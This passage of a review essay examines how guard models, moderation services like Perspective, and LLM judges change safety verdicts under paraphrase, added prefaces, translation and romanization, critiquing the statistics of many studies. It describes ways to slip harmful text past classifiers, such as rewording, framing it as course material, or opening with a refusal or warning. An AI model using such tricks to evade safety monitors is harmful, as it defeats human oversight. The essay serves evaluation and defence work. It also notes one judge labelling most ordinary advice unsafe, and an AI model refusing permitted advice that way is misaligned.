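The first column counts an answer as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the classifier's verdict, which inflates the figures. If flips are independent, a classifier that flips on 5% of individual paraphrases will flip at least once on 23% of answers with five paraphrases each, and on 40% of answers with ten. Counting any flip is reasonable if the worry is an attacker who can keep trying new wordings, and for that case the figures are alarming, since they suggest that rewording could often get a confidently rejected answer past a guard model. They are much less informative about how a guard model handles one ordinary rewording.

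The first column also seems to rest on very few answers. Pinneri and Louizos don't give the counts, but the percentages match simple fractions, such as 17 of 32 for 53.12% and 5 of 14 for 35.71%. Multiples of these counts would fit too, but such simple fractions would be unlikely in every row if the bands held thousands of answers. If 5 of 14 answers flipped, the true rate could plausibly be from 16% to 61%. The "confidently safe" band must be much larger, because a rate of 0.06% is impossible with fewer than about 1,500 answers.

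Selection probably adds to the problem. When nearly all answers score as safe, some of the few with very low scores will have scored low because of how they happened to be worded, and their paraphrases will tend to score higher.

A smaller test is more convincing. The researchers wrote variations on a chatbot's refusal by hand and had the guard models score them as answers to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave every variation an average score of about 0.96 or more, but for at least one prompt, replacing the standard refusal with "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" shifted the score by 0.99, almost the whole scale. This was a classifier error, because changing the subject is harmless however a chatbot words it. The high averages imply that such errors were rare.

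### Whether the paraphrases kept the meaning

Qwen checked the paraphrases it wrote, so their reliability depends heavily on how well it recognizes sentences with the same meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested this on 1,379 sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. If a rating of 4 or more counts as the same meaning, only 64% of the pairs Qwen accepted had the same meaning, and it rejected 43% of the pairs that should have been accepted. The paper's main text mentions a precision of over 90% on high-similarity pairs, but by this standard Qwen's precision exceeded 90% only with confidence cut-offs so strict that it accepted at most 24 pairs.

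The 64% probably makes the filter look worse than it was, because only a quarter of the test pairs had the same meaning, whereas most attempted paraphrases presumably keep the original meaning. If 80% of the candidates kept it and Qwen's error rates stayed the same, about 4% of the accepted paraphrases would be bad. But one bad paraphrase can be enough to make an answer count as flipped, and with ten paraphrases per answer, about 36% of answers would have at least one bad paraphrase.

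Qwen's instructions also told it to compare meaning "regardless of style", so it had no reason to reject a paraphrase that kept the claim but changed the tone. Some of the published examples have this fault. In one, "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", and Llama Guard 3 8B lowered its score from 0.50 to 0.02. That change is arguably right, because the paraphrase turns bureaucratic prose into a familiar xenophobic taunt. In another example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", which lets authorized people in, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

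The study therefore shows that these guard models can change a label because of wording alone, but its flip rates also include an unknown number of justified changes.

### Newer guard models

Tests from 2026 show large differences between models. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards for AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for instance by sending emails. A guard reads the user's request and the agent's record so far, then allows or blocks the next action. They reworded 58 requests in six ways, including typing errors, a terse style and a human paraphrase, and left the actions unchanged. As a placebo, they changed only the spacing.

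Only two guards changed their verdicts noticeably more often after rewording than after the placebo: ShieldAgent, by 3.5 percentage points, and AgentDoG, by 1.8. For the other 17, the excess was at most 1.4 points. The placebo matters most for gpt-oss-120b, which changed 12% to 15% of its verdicts after rewording and 12.7% after the placebo. Without the placebo result, it would look fragile to rewording.

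Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no verdicts when the researchers reworded the user's request or removed it entirely, so its consistency under rewording shows only that its verdicts didn't depend on the request. The experiment reworded the background to each decision rather than what was being judged, which makes it an easier test than Pinneri and Louizos's.

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers on chatbot replies. They left each reply unchanged and added fixed text before or after it, because a paraphrase might have altered the content. A preface presenting a harmful reply as university course material turned 12.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct "unsafe" labels into "safe", compared with a repeat disagreement of 0.3%. No added text changed the label from OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on more than 1.2% of replies, which is below its repeat disagreement of 1.5%.

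Zhou and colleagues separate additions that only set a tone, such as a disclaimer, from those that make a new claim, such as the one about the course. On Llama Guard 4, tone-only additions flipped 1.7% of correct labels, and those making a new claim flipped 5.3%. Most of the effect came from text that arguably changed what the whole message asserted, though the harmful part remained and the correct label was still "unsafe". GPT-4o-mini, an automated judge in the study, was most vulnerable to a token refusal placed before the harmful text.

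Refusal wording misleads guard models too. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that reliance on such wording is widespread but varies between model families, and that smaller models are generally more vulnerable.

### Training a guard model to be consistent

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose is to train a guard model towards one shared target score for each set of paraphrases. Training reduces the average distance between the scores and the target:

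loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) ÷ n

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores of the n paraphrases and t is the target score. This L1 loss is zero only when every paraphrase's score equals t.

Training guard models to match the mean score of a set of paraphrases made them more lenient. Their safety scores rose until some models rated no answers as confidently unsafe. Their accuracy on BeaverTails, a benchmark of chatbot answers with human safety labels, fell by about 1%. The scores probably rose because those very close to 1 are hard to change, so training raises the low scores in a set more than it lowers the high ones.

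Their alternative is a "skew-aware" target. The procedure converts each score p to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which spreads out scores near 0 and 1, and then uses the quartiles to check whether the scores are skewed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, and if a few score much lower, it is the 75th. If the set is roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, a slightly cautious choice. The table shows the calculation for two invented sets.

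| Scores of five paraphrases | Mean | Median | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0.20, 0.60, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In the top row, training on the mean would teach the model to call all five wordings safe, although the model labelled three of them unsafe. The skew-aware target avoids this. In the bottom row, the skew-aware target is more lenient than the mean. That is right if the 0.20 was a mistake, but if it belonged to the one paraphrase that added an insult, the training teaches the model to overlook the insult.

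### How large the gains were

Accuracy on BeaverTails rose for five of the six models after training with the skew-aware target. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points, which Pinneri and Louizos report as a relative improvement of about 2.5%. Both ShieldGemma models stayed below 50%, worse than random guessing, even though their reported flip rates fell by 48% and 81%.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in variability across paraphrases, which matches the fall in the average flip rate from 36.1% to 14.9%. That average gives the three bands equal weight, however few answers they contain, and it can fall even when no label changes. The researchers tried temperature scaling, which divides every log-odds score by a constant. This moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but never across it, so every flip remains. It still cut the average from 36.1% to 21.1%, only by moving answers between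 bands.

Splitting the answers at 0.5 avoids most of this problem:

| Guard model | Flips among answers labelled unsafe, before and after training | Flips among answers labelled safe, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79% → 37% | 1.3% → 2.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% → 50% | 0.5% → 1.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67% → 47% | 4.3% → 3.6% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 80% → 65% | 1.5% → 2.3% |
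| ShieldGemma 2B | 64% → 34% | 0.8% → 3.6% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59% → 36% | 1.1% → 1.8% |

Flips became rarer among answers labelled unsafe but more common among those labelled safe in five of the six models, and the large majority of answers are labelled safe. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the smallest counts that fit the exact percentages are 39 answers labelled unsafe before training and 87 after. If those counts are right, the total number of flips in a test of 1,600 answers would have risen from about 51 to about 76. This reconstruction is rough, but it suggests the training may have made some models less consistent overall.

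The effect on calibration was also mixed. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time. Calibration error fell by 35% for the smaller Llama Guard and by less for the larger one and both ShieldGemma models. It rose for the two Granite Guardian models, which had been the best calibrated, from 0.047 to 0.089 and from 0.087 to 0.127.

The researchers tested whether the training carried over to new kinds of wording by having answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legalese, melodrama and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates (six models and three bands), 14 fell and four rose. Three of the increases were among confidently safe answers, where the rate for Granite Guardian 8B rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. It is debatable whether these labels should be stable at all. One of the examples is a demand to take down the Mexican flag, which may well strike readers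 as less hostile in pirate talk.

### For and against rewarding consistency

Penalizing a classifier for inconsistency trains it to make mistakes when two wordings deserve different labels. It must be wrong about one of them if it gives both the same label. If 10% of the pairs in a test are like this, a perfectly consistent classifier will mislabel at least 5% of the texts. *LLM in the Loop*, a 2025 paper on detoxifying hate speech, produces such pairs on purpose and calls its non-hateful rewrites "semantically faithful".

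Image classifiers can have a similar problem. According to *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), models trained to ignore small changes to a picture can become too invariant and miss changes that alter what the picture shows. The extreme case for harm labels is a classifier that labels everything safe, so its label never changes, even when a rewording makes the text harmful.

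Defenders of consistency training can reply that these problems come from careless training pairs and incomplete scoring, not from consistency itself. Developers could train only on pairs that people have checked for harm as well as meaning, and count a pair as a success only if both labels are correct. A classifier that labels everything safe would then fail every harmful pair. Tests like the one on negated hate would show whether a classifier had learned to ignore differences that matter.

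I find this reply persuasive in principle, but current methods only partly live up to it.

Pinneri and Louizos measured accuracy as well as consistency, but they measured it on BeaverTails answers that hadn't been paraphrased, so the result can't show whether the labels the paraphrases converged on were correct. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) comes closer to verified pairs. It tests how consistently language models refuse, using 10,000 prompts grouped into clusters of paraphrases that passed checks for similar meaning, different wording and harmlessness. But software checked for harmlessness, and it may have removed the borderline wordings that would be most informative in a consistency test.

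A classifier that scores the same after paraphrasing can still score lower than another version on the original wording. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) retested a guardrail for long conversations after GPT-4o-mini had paraphrased the test's templates. Only one trained version ranked harmful conversations above harmless ones equally well on both tests, scoring 0.919 out of 1. The standard version scored 0.997 on the original wording.

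Developers can also use inconsistent scores as a warning without training the inconsistency away. In *SFCoT* (2026), a system that monitors a language model's reasoning generates several paraphrases of any step with an ambiguous safety score and intervenes if their scores vary too much. This check misses errors when every wording gets the same wrong score.

Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* instead uses paraphrases to set a separate threshold for each prompt. At their default thresholds, five classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation tool, rejected 5–92% of paraphrases of harmless prompts. The new thresholds brought false alarms down to 11–23%, but detection of real attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards fell from 36–100% to 10–42%.

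A narrower fix may be safer when developers know which cue is misleading the classifier. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, suppressing a few internal components of guard models substantially reduced the errors caused by refusal wording. The models still recognized most genuine refusals, and their accuracy on ordinary harmful text was largely unchanged.

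## Classifiers and automated judges tested on translations

A text can get a different label after translation because the translation is milder or harsher than the original, or because the classifier handles the second language differently. Researchers need an extra step to tell these causes apart, such as translating in the opposite direction or asking people which label was right. Many published comparisons skip that step, so their results are easy to misread.

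### Perspective in German and Portuguese

Much of the older evidence concerns Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that news sites and platforms such as Reddit have used to screen comments. It scores a text from 0 to 1 for how likely readers are to find it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Perspective still runs as of early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody will be able to repeat these experiments.

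Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, scored the toxicity of about 1.2 million German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, both in the original and in English machine translation. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the median gap between a German tweet and its own translation was 0.085. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after translation.

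A translator that drops swearwords would produce the same pattern, so the researchers also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English. They report similar results. Since both versions are translations, a general tendency of translation to soften a text can't explain the gap.

The German scores also looked faulty in themselves, because more than 10% of them shared a handful of values, identical to eight decimal places. The researchers could not trace these values to umlauts or particular words.

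At a threshold of 0.7, which Perspective recommended, a moderator would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Nogara and colleagues also conclude that the bias grows with toxicity, because the gap between the German and English scores correlates at 0.9 with the German score. Much of that correlation is arithmetic, since the gap is the German score minus the English one. If nearly all the English scores are close to zero, the gap nearly equals the German score.

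*Should We Translate?* (Kobellarz and Silva, 2022) reports a similar drop for Portuguese. Kobellarz and Silva collected 128,898 comments on Brazil's 2018 presidential election from two news sites and translated them into English with Microsoft's Azure service. Perspective's toxicity scores fell most for comments it had rated highly toxic in Portuguese. The score for one comment accusing the Workers' Party of sinking Brazil fell from 0.637 to 0.097, although the translation was adequate.

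Kobellarz and Silva mainly suspect the translator, because Perspective gave similar scores to very toxic comments written in either language, and likewise to neutral ones. But they had chosen those comments as extremes, so this check would not detect a scorer that treats the two languages differently only in the middle of the range.

*From One to Many* (2024) reports a smaller test in the opposite direction, in which 50 plainly toxic English sentences were translated into Portuguese with Google Translate. Of these, 34 scored higher in Portuguese. If either version were equally likely to score higher, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. Softening by the translator would have lowered the Portuguese scores in this test. Together, the two studies suggest that Perspective rated Portuguese higher whether it was the original or the translation.

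This may be because the Portuguese and English scores came from different classifiers, since Kobellarz and Silva describe Perspective as running a separate model for each language.

Perspective also changed over time. *Aya Model* (2024) took prompts that had been rated non-toxic in English and translated them into 13 other languages. German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese had about 5% more toxic prompts than the rest. But Perspective now rated 0.3% of the English prompts as toxic too, which the paper attributes to unannounced changes in the service. Anyone who compares new German scores with stored English ones could therefore mistake an update to Perspective for an effect of language.

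### Which language had the wrong label

A gap between two scores doesn't show which one is wrong. Kobellarz and Silva asked three volunteers to read comments in Portuguese and choose the better of two scores, without knowing which score belonged to which language. For 100 comments drawn at random from the 10,000 with the largest gaps, the Portuguese score got 53.3% of the votes, or about 160 of 300, which would often happen by chance. On a random sample, the Portuguese scores did slightly better, at 57.7%. These results only weakly support the paper's advice to keep comments in their original language.

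In *Investigating the Effect of Machine-Translation on Automated Classification of Toxic Comments*, Roy, Suresh and colleagues ran Perspective on human-labelled Wikipedia discussion comments in five languages and again on Google's English translations. The paper gives the share of labels that matched, and the other columns below can be calculated from its accuracy, precision and recall figures. In Portuguese, for example, Perspective caught 98.5% of the toxic comments, but only 34.2% of its flags were correct. Together with the overall accuracy of 57.8%, these figures imply that it flagged about 64% of all comments.

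| Original language | Same label after translation | Toxic according to people | Flagged in the original | Flagged in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 84.0% | 37% | 20% | 30% |
| Italian | 86.8% | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| Spanish | 85.5% | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| Russian | 81.5% | 32% | 13% | 28% |
| Portuguese | 61.4% | 22% | 64% | 26% |

In every language, the share of comments Perspective flagged in English translation is closer to the share people called toxic than the share it flagged in the original. Perspective could still have flagged the wrong comments in English. In Portuguese, however, translation changed its label from toxic to non-toxic for 38.4% of all comments, and people had called only 22% toxic, so at least two in five of those changes corrected a wrong label.

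Roy and colleagues worry about comments that "became toxic" in translation, as did 636 of the 3,296 Russian comments that had passed in the original. Perspective missed most of the toxic comments in Russian, so some of the 636 were probably toxic all along. Translating into English can be more accurate in other languages too. Across 17 languages, Bell and colleagues found that translation-based systems beat classifiers trained on a different kind of data in 81.3% of cases.

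### Urdu posts and their English translations

Unlike Perspective, a general language model is a single model for all its languages, but its labels can also change when a text is translated. In the Urdu study, Kara-Isitt and colleagues told each of the five models to translate the posts without softening them, then label its own translations as hateful, offensive or normal. The results cover about 4,500 texts per model from five datasets, two of which contain romanized or code-switched text.

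| Model | Labels that changed | Flagged only in English | All other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.9% | 4.3% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.3% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o | 18.0% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3% | 6.5% | 20.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 31.6% | 9.9% | 21.7% |

The paper focuses on posts flagged only in English, which it calls "missed in Urdu". These are a minority of the changes for every model. The last column, obtained by subtraction, combines posts flagged only in Urdu with posts that moved between "hateful" and "offensive". A moderator who translated everything into English would miss the posts flagged only in Urdu. The paper gives no separate rate for these posts, but one of its charts shows many of them for the two smaller models, Llama and Qwen.

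Comparisons between models on this measure also need care. The paper's significance test shows no difference at all between Claude Sonnet 4.5 (3.6%) and Llama-3.1-8B (6.5%). With more than 4,000 texts for each model, a gap that large would be far beyond chance, so the test can't have compared those two rates.

All five models labelled 1,216 of the study's roughly 5,400 texts normal before translation, although the original annotators had labelled them hateful. Kara-Isitt and colleagues haven't reviewed these texts, and some of the human labels may be wrong or rest on a broader definition of hate. If most of the labels are right, however, the models miss far more hate through mistakes they all share than through label changes in translation.

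### Whether the models understood the Urdu

Kara-Isitt and colleagues describe the missed posts as "not a failure of comprehension but of script-conditioned safety behaviour". This is somewhat plausible, because the model translated the posts itself and detected the harm in the translation, so it apparently had access to the meaning of the Urdu.

The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody checked the translations. If a model mistranslated a harmless post as an insult, it would correctly flag the English version, and the study would count the harmless original as missed harm. The paper's limitations section states that the design can't distinguish translation quality from consistent classification.

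Even with perfect translations, the models might not have understood the Urdu posts when labelling them. They had to label each post in a single word, and a model may only be able to extract the meaning if it can write out a translation first. Poor comprehension could also explain why the two small models changed the most labels and missed the most posts, but so could weaker safety training. The models labelled each version only once, so some of the changes could be variation that would also appear if a model labelled the same text twice.

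A better test would use translations corrected by bilingual people and ask the models factual questions about each Urdu post. If the missed harm were concentrated in posts that a model had misunderstood, poor comprehension would be the likelier cause. Nawal and colleagues used similar questions in a study of harmful requests and found that some small models gave fewer harmful answers in other languages mainly because they hadn't understood the request.

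The choice of translator also mattered. For 125 of the texts, Kara-Isitt and colleagues replaced the model's own translation with one from Google Translate or NLLB-200, an open translation model. They could retest only three of the five models because the companies hosting the other two had withdrawn access.

| Share of labels that changed | Own translation | Google Translate | NLLB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
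| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 12.0% | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 15.2% | 24.0% |

Switching from Google to NLLB-200 raised these three models' flip rates by 7 to 13 percentage points, whereas the models were only about two points apart in the main experiment. Kara-Isitt and colleagues plausibly attribute the increase to poor translations from NLLB-200.

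### Six judges, six languages and ten rewordings

Vishnubhotla and colleagues gave automated judges a longer task than assigning one label to a short post. GPT-4o mini answered 300 questions that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It also answered 56 questions about violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers then translated the questions and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six judges assessed whether each answer was safe, whether it was a refusal and whether it carried enough warnings, among other things.

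The researchers also had GPT-4o mini reword each advice answer in ten ways, for instance more formally, more briefly or with the verdict moved to the end. They left out the violence answers, most of which were refusals or standard disclaimers with little to vary. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for the question "Is the response safe?", with raw agreement in brackets.

| Judge | Advice, six languages | Violence, six languages | Advice, reworded |
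|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 (87%) | 0.80 (95%) | 0.34 (78%) |
| GPT-4o mini | undefined (100%) | 0.50 (85%) | 0.13 (99%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.58 (80%) | 0.76 (94%) | 0.65 (85%) |
| Command A | 0.09 (99%) | 0.37 (95%) | 0.08 (98%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.51 (98%) | 0.79 (97%) | 0.49 (98%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.29 (99%) | 0.75 (95%) | 0.63 (98%) |

Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that the judges are more reliable on violence than on advice. Alpha supports this for every judge that can be compared, but raw agreement supports it only for Gemini and Claude Haiku. GPT-4o mini changed its verdicts much more often on violence than on advice, and the other three did so slightly more often.

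The two measures disagree because most judges called nearly every advice answer safe. GPT-4o mini, which was judging its own writing, gave every answer the same label in all six languages, which leaves alpha undefined and makes it useless for finding unsafe advice. Command A's alpha of 0.09 means that an unsafe verdict in English was a poor guide to its verdict on the same answer in Hindi. On violence, the judges gave a mix of labels, and those labels mostly stayed the same across languages.

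Claude Haiku had the lowest raw agreement on translated advice but the highest alpha. It called most advice answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The other judges evidently applied a more permissive rule. As a result, agreement between judges on the safety of advice was no better than chance in any language, with alphas from −0.04 to −0.01. On violence, alpha ranged from 0.61 in French to 0.42 in Telugu.

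Some of the changed verdicts on reworded advice may have been right. Two of the ten rewordings made the answer's endorsement stronger or more cautious, and a confident assessment of someone's credit score is arguably less safe than a hedged one. The judges made clearer mistakes on translated answers. In one case, Gemini called an English answer safe and its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, although the English had none either. The judges ran at their default temperatures without repeated trials, so the verdict could also have changed between two runs on the English answer.

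### Judges compared with people in ten languages

Consistency would matter less if the judges agreed with people in each language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of that agreement by government AI safety bodies from several countries. The bodies translated prompts into nine languages and collected answers from Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. An automated judge and people each decided whether the answers were acceptable. The paper doesn't name the judge.

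| Language | Judge and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Kiswahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Japanese | 18.9% |

These figures are not flip rates because, as in *IndicSafe*, the models wrote a new answer in each language, so the judge assessed different texts. Each figure also depends on how strict that language's annotators were, and there were often only a few of them. The 18.9% could mean that the judge handles Japanese poorly or that the Japanese annotators were stricter.

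The judge matched the annotators much better in Kiswahili than in Japanese, although Kiswahili has far less text online, so the order of the languages doesn't suggest that the judge simply did worse where it had seen less text. The mix of prompts explains some of the pattern. Jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where the institutes tested them, and the Cantonese test contained none.

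Across languages, the judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though it then gave the harmful information. In one example, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named person's lock of hair. The answer mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained which hairs would work. The judge accepted the answer, but the human annotator did not. Refusal wording similarly misleads guard models in English, so translation is not the source of this weakness.

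Vij and colleagues also examined cases where an answer was acceptable in English but not in another language, or the reverse. More than 80% of these mismatches came from real differences between the answers rather than from the annotators' subjectivity. This is evidence that chatbots behave differently across languages, so a difference in labels is not necessarily a labelling error.

### Igbo and Swahili answers translated into English

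Nawal and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the answer fixed and changing only its language. GPT-4o scored each chatbot's answer to a harmful request on a five-point scale of harm, both in its original language and in NLLB-200's English translation. A score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The rows below separate answers to requests written in the same language as the answer from answers to requests written in English.

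| Answers | Harmful before translation | Harmful after | Became harmful | Became harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, Igbo request | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 of 163 | 14 of 163 |
| Igbo, English request | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 of 169 | 4 of 169 |
| Swahili, Swahili request | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 of 148 | 7 of 148 |
| Swahili, English request | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 of 171 | 9 of 171 |

In the first three rows, the labels shifted towards "harmful" by more than chance would explain, even after a correction for multiple tests. The fourth row shows no shift. Labels for answers in Lao and Haitian Creole also shifted towards "harmful", but the samples were too small to be conclusive.

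GPT-4o may overlook harm in Igbo that it recognizes in English. Or the translation system may have turned clumsy or garbled instructions into fluent ones, which would actually be more useful to a criminal. Nobody labelled the Igbo or Swahili answers by hand, so the data can't show which explanation is right.

Using a second translator made little difference to the overall agreement, but it showed how noisy the labels are. When the researchers translated a smaller set with Microsoft's system, GPT-4o gave the two English versions of an Igbo answer the same label 72.6% of the time in the first experiment. It gave the Microsoft version and the Igbo original the same label equally often. All three labels agreed for only 60.3% of those answers. Nawal and colleagues cite the comparison between translators as evidence that their labels are stable, but 60.3% agreement is weak evidence for that.

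Many of the labels that changed had scores close to the cut-off. If only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, GPT-4o's labels before and after the NLLB-200 translation matched for about 90% to 95% of the Igbo and Swahili answers. A team that needs labels to hold across languages could reasonably have a person review answers that score 3.

The researchers also had Gemini 3.1 Pro label answers in their original languages. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.1% of Igbo answers and 86.4% of Swahili answers, and it labeled fewer answers harmful than GPT-4o did. If Gemini was right, GPT-4o already labeled too many answers harmful before translation, and labeled even more of them harmful in English. If GPT-4o was right about the English versions, both models labeled too few Igbo answers harmful. The higher harm rate in English therefore doesn't prove that the English labels are the accurate ones.

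### Which kinds of harm hold steady

These systems recognize explicit harm more easily than subtle harm in any language. In May 2024, de Wynter and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard and versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, on RTP-LX, their collection of toxic prompts in 28 languages. The models' labels matched those of native speakers fairly well for violence, sexual content and insults, but much less well for bias, attacks on identity and microaggressions (small slights that depend on context).

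The human annotators agreed about equally well across all the categories, so human disagreement doesn't seem to explain the models' difficulty with the subtle ones. The models also tended to treat each harm as either absent or explicit, and seldom used the middle score meant for sentences that are harmful in context.

Much of this does not show up in overall accuracy. Llama Guard had the highest raw agreement with people of the ten models, but it ranked almost last on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Most of the scores in the data were low, so a model could match many of them by rarely finding harm. At the other extreme, Gemma 2B flagged about 40% of the harmless sentences. Several of these models had little or no official support for languages other than English, so the results are better evidence of how models perform outside their intended languages than of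 what was possible in 2024.

Safety classifiers can label a prompt differently once it is translated, even when its wording is explicit. In *The Problem with Safety Classification is not just the Models*, Vajjala (2025) ran five classifiers on prompts in 18 languages. The smaller Granite Guardian model, one of the better performers, flagged an English question about the best way to set someone on fire but passed it in Bengali, Javanese, Korean, Swahili and Vietnamese. It also flagged an English question about how to make a train crash but passed it in four other languages.

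These are clear errors by the classifier, assuming the native speakers translated the prompts accurately. A request for help burning someone alive is harmful in any language and by any reader's standard.

Some of the original benchmark labels were doubtful. Vajjala found "Who are the people getting married?" among the prompts that MultiJail labels as harmful. A classifier that passes this question in nine languages and flags it in a tenth is scored as making nine mistakes when it has made only one. Low detection rates in some languages may therefore partly reflect classifiers correctly passing harmless prompts, and a classifier that flags too much will look better than it should. Both Granite Guardian models flagged too much on RTP-LX, and their accuracy on safe prompts fell furthest behind in languages such as Swahili, Thai and Hindi.

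Harms defined by law can change with the reader's location. The Cantonese part of the multi-country exercise used prompts written for Hong Kong, but the annotators judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test for copyright violations using T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was harmless there, however accurately it was translated.

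### Whether newer models are steadier

Some results suggest that models are improving. On RTP-LX, the Llama 3 models agreed with people more than the Llama 2 models did, and the newer version of Mistral 7B also did better than the older one. In the Urdu study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o changed roughly half as many labels as the two small open models did.

The models' size may explain the Urdu result better than their age. Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B are much smaller than typical frontier models, but they came out around the same time as GPT-4o. Among the three stronger models, the newer two changed about two percentage points fewer labels than GPT-4o. That is a small gain for a year or more of development, and smaller than the effect of switching translators.

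These studies mostly use later models to check an earlier model's labels. GPT-5.5 agreed with GPT-4o on 88.5% of the answers to harmful requests in seven languages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with GPT-4o less often in the lower-resource languages. Neither later model labelled the same answer before and after translation, so the results don't show whether their labels are more consistent across translations. A small study could test this with Nawal and colleagues' Igbo and Swahili answers. Each model would label every version several times, and native speakers would decide which labels are right.

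## Classifiers tested on transliterated and code-switched text

The Hindi version of the landlord sentence can be romanized as *Mera makaan maalik gadha hai*. The words stay the same, and many people who read one form online also read the other, so a classifier that flags only one form has probably made a mistake. Transliteration is therefore a stricter test of a classifier than translation or paraphrase, after which a changed label may well be right.

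Code-switching is nearly as strict a test as transliteration. *Mera landlord gadha hai* replaces two Hindi words with an English one, which could change the tone a little, but the insult and the likely readers stay the same.

### Why script matters to a language model

Romanized text is difficult for classifiers partly because it has no standard spelling. A classifier's training data may contain *gadha* many times but never *gadhaa*. Romanization can also erase distinctions. Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) point out in *BanglaShield* that the Bangla alphabet marks vowel length and has several letters that people all romanize as *s*. A classifier, like a reader, has to work out the intended word from context.

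Even small irregularities in a text can make a classifier perform worse. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a moderation classifier of the same name that Singapore's government uses. The researchers added random misspellings, capitals and punctuation to Singlish texts and compared F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful texts a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The score of OpenAI's moderation tool fell from 64.0 to 52.2 out of 100, while LionGuard 2's fell only from 87.1 to 85.6.

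Romanization also changes how a model's tokenizer splits words. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens for about 10,000 strings in each of twelve South Asian languages, both in native script and as romanized by native speakers. Romanized Bangla needed 0.32 times as many tokens as Bangla script with GPT-4's tokenizer, 0.96 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.64 times as many with that of Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports an average ratio of 1.84 for another such model, using machine-romanized text. Tokenizers seem to produce fewer tokens for whichever script is most common on a language's web pages. *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter* (2026) found this for all five languages it compared. For example, Ukrainian needed fewer tokens in Cyrillic, and Serbian needed fewer in Latin script.

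Token counts alone explain little, however. GPT-4.1 mini uses the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, so it needs nearly the same number of tokens for Bangla in either script. Yet when Kabir and colleagues tested it, it passed 51.8% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 61.2% of the same prompts when they were romanized. How often those tokens appeared in that order in the training data may matter more than how many there are.

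Models also represent native and romanized text differently. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched four Llama and Gemma models for internal units that respond mainly to one language. For languages with non-Latin scripts, typically fewer than 30% of the units tied to the native or romanized form were tied to both. Romanized text also shared almost no units with English, so the models don't simply process it as unusual English. The separation remained in the larger models, which understood romanized text better. However, these units indicate a text's language and script, and a model could keep the two forms separate while using the same internal features to detect harm in both.

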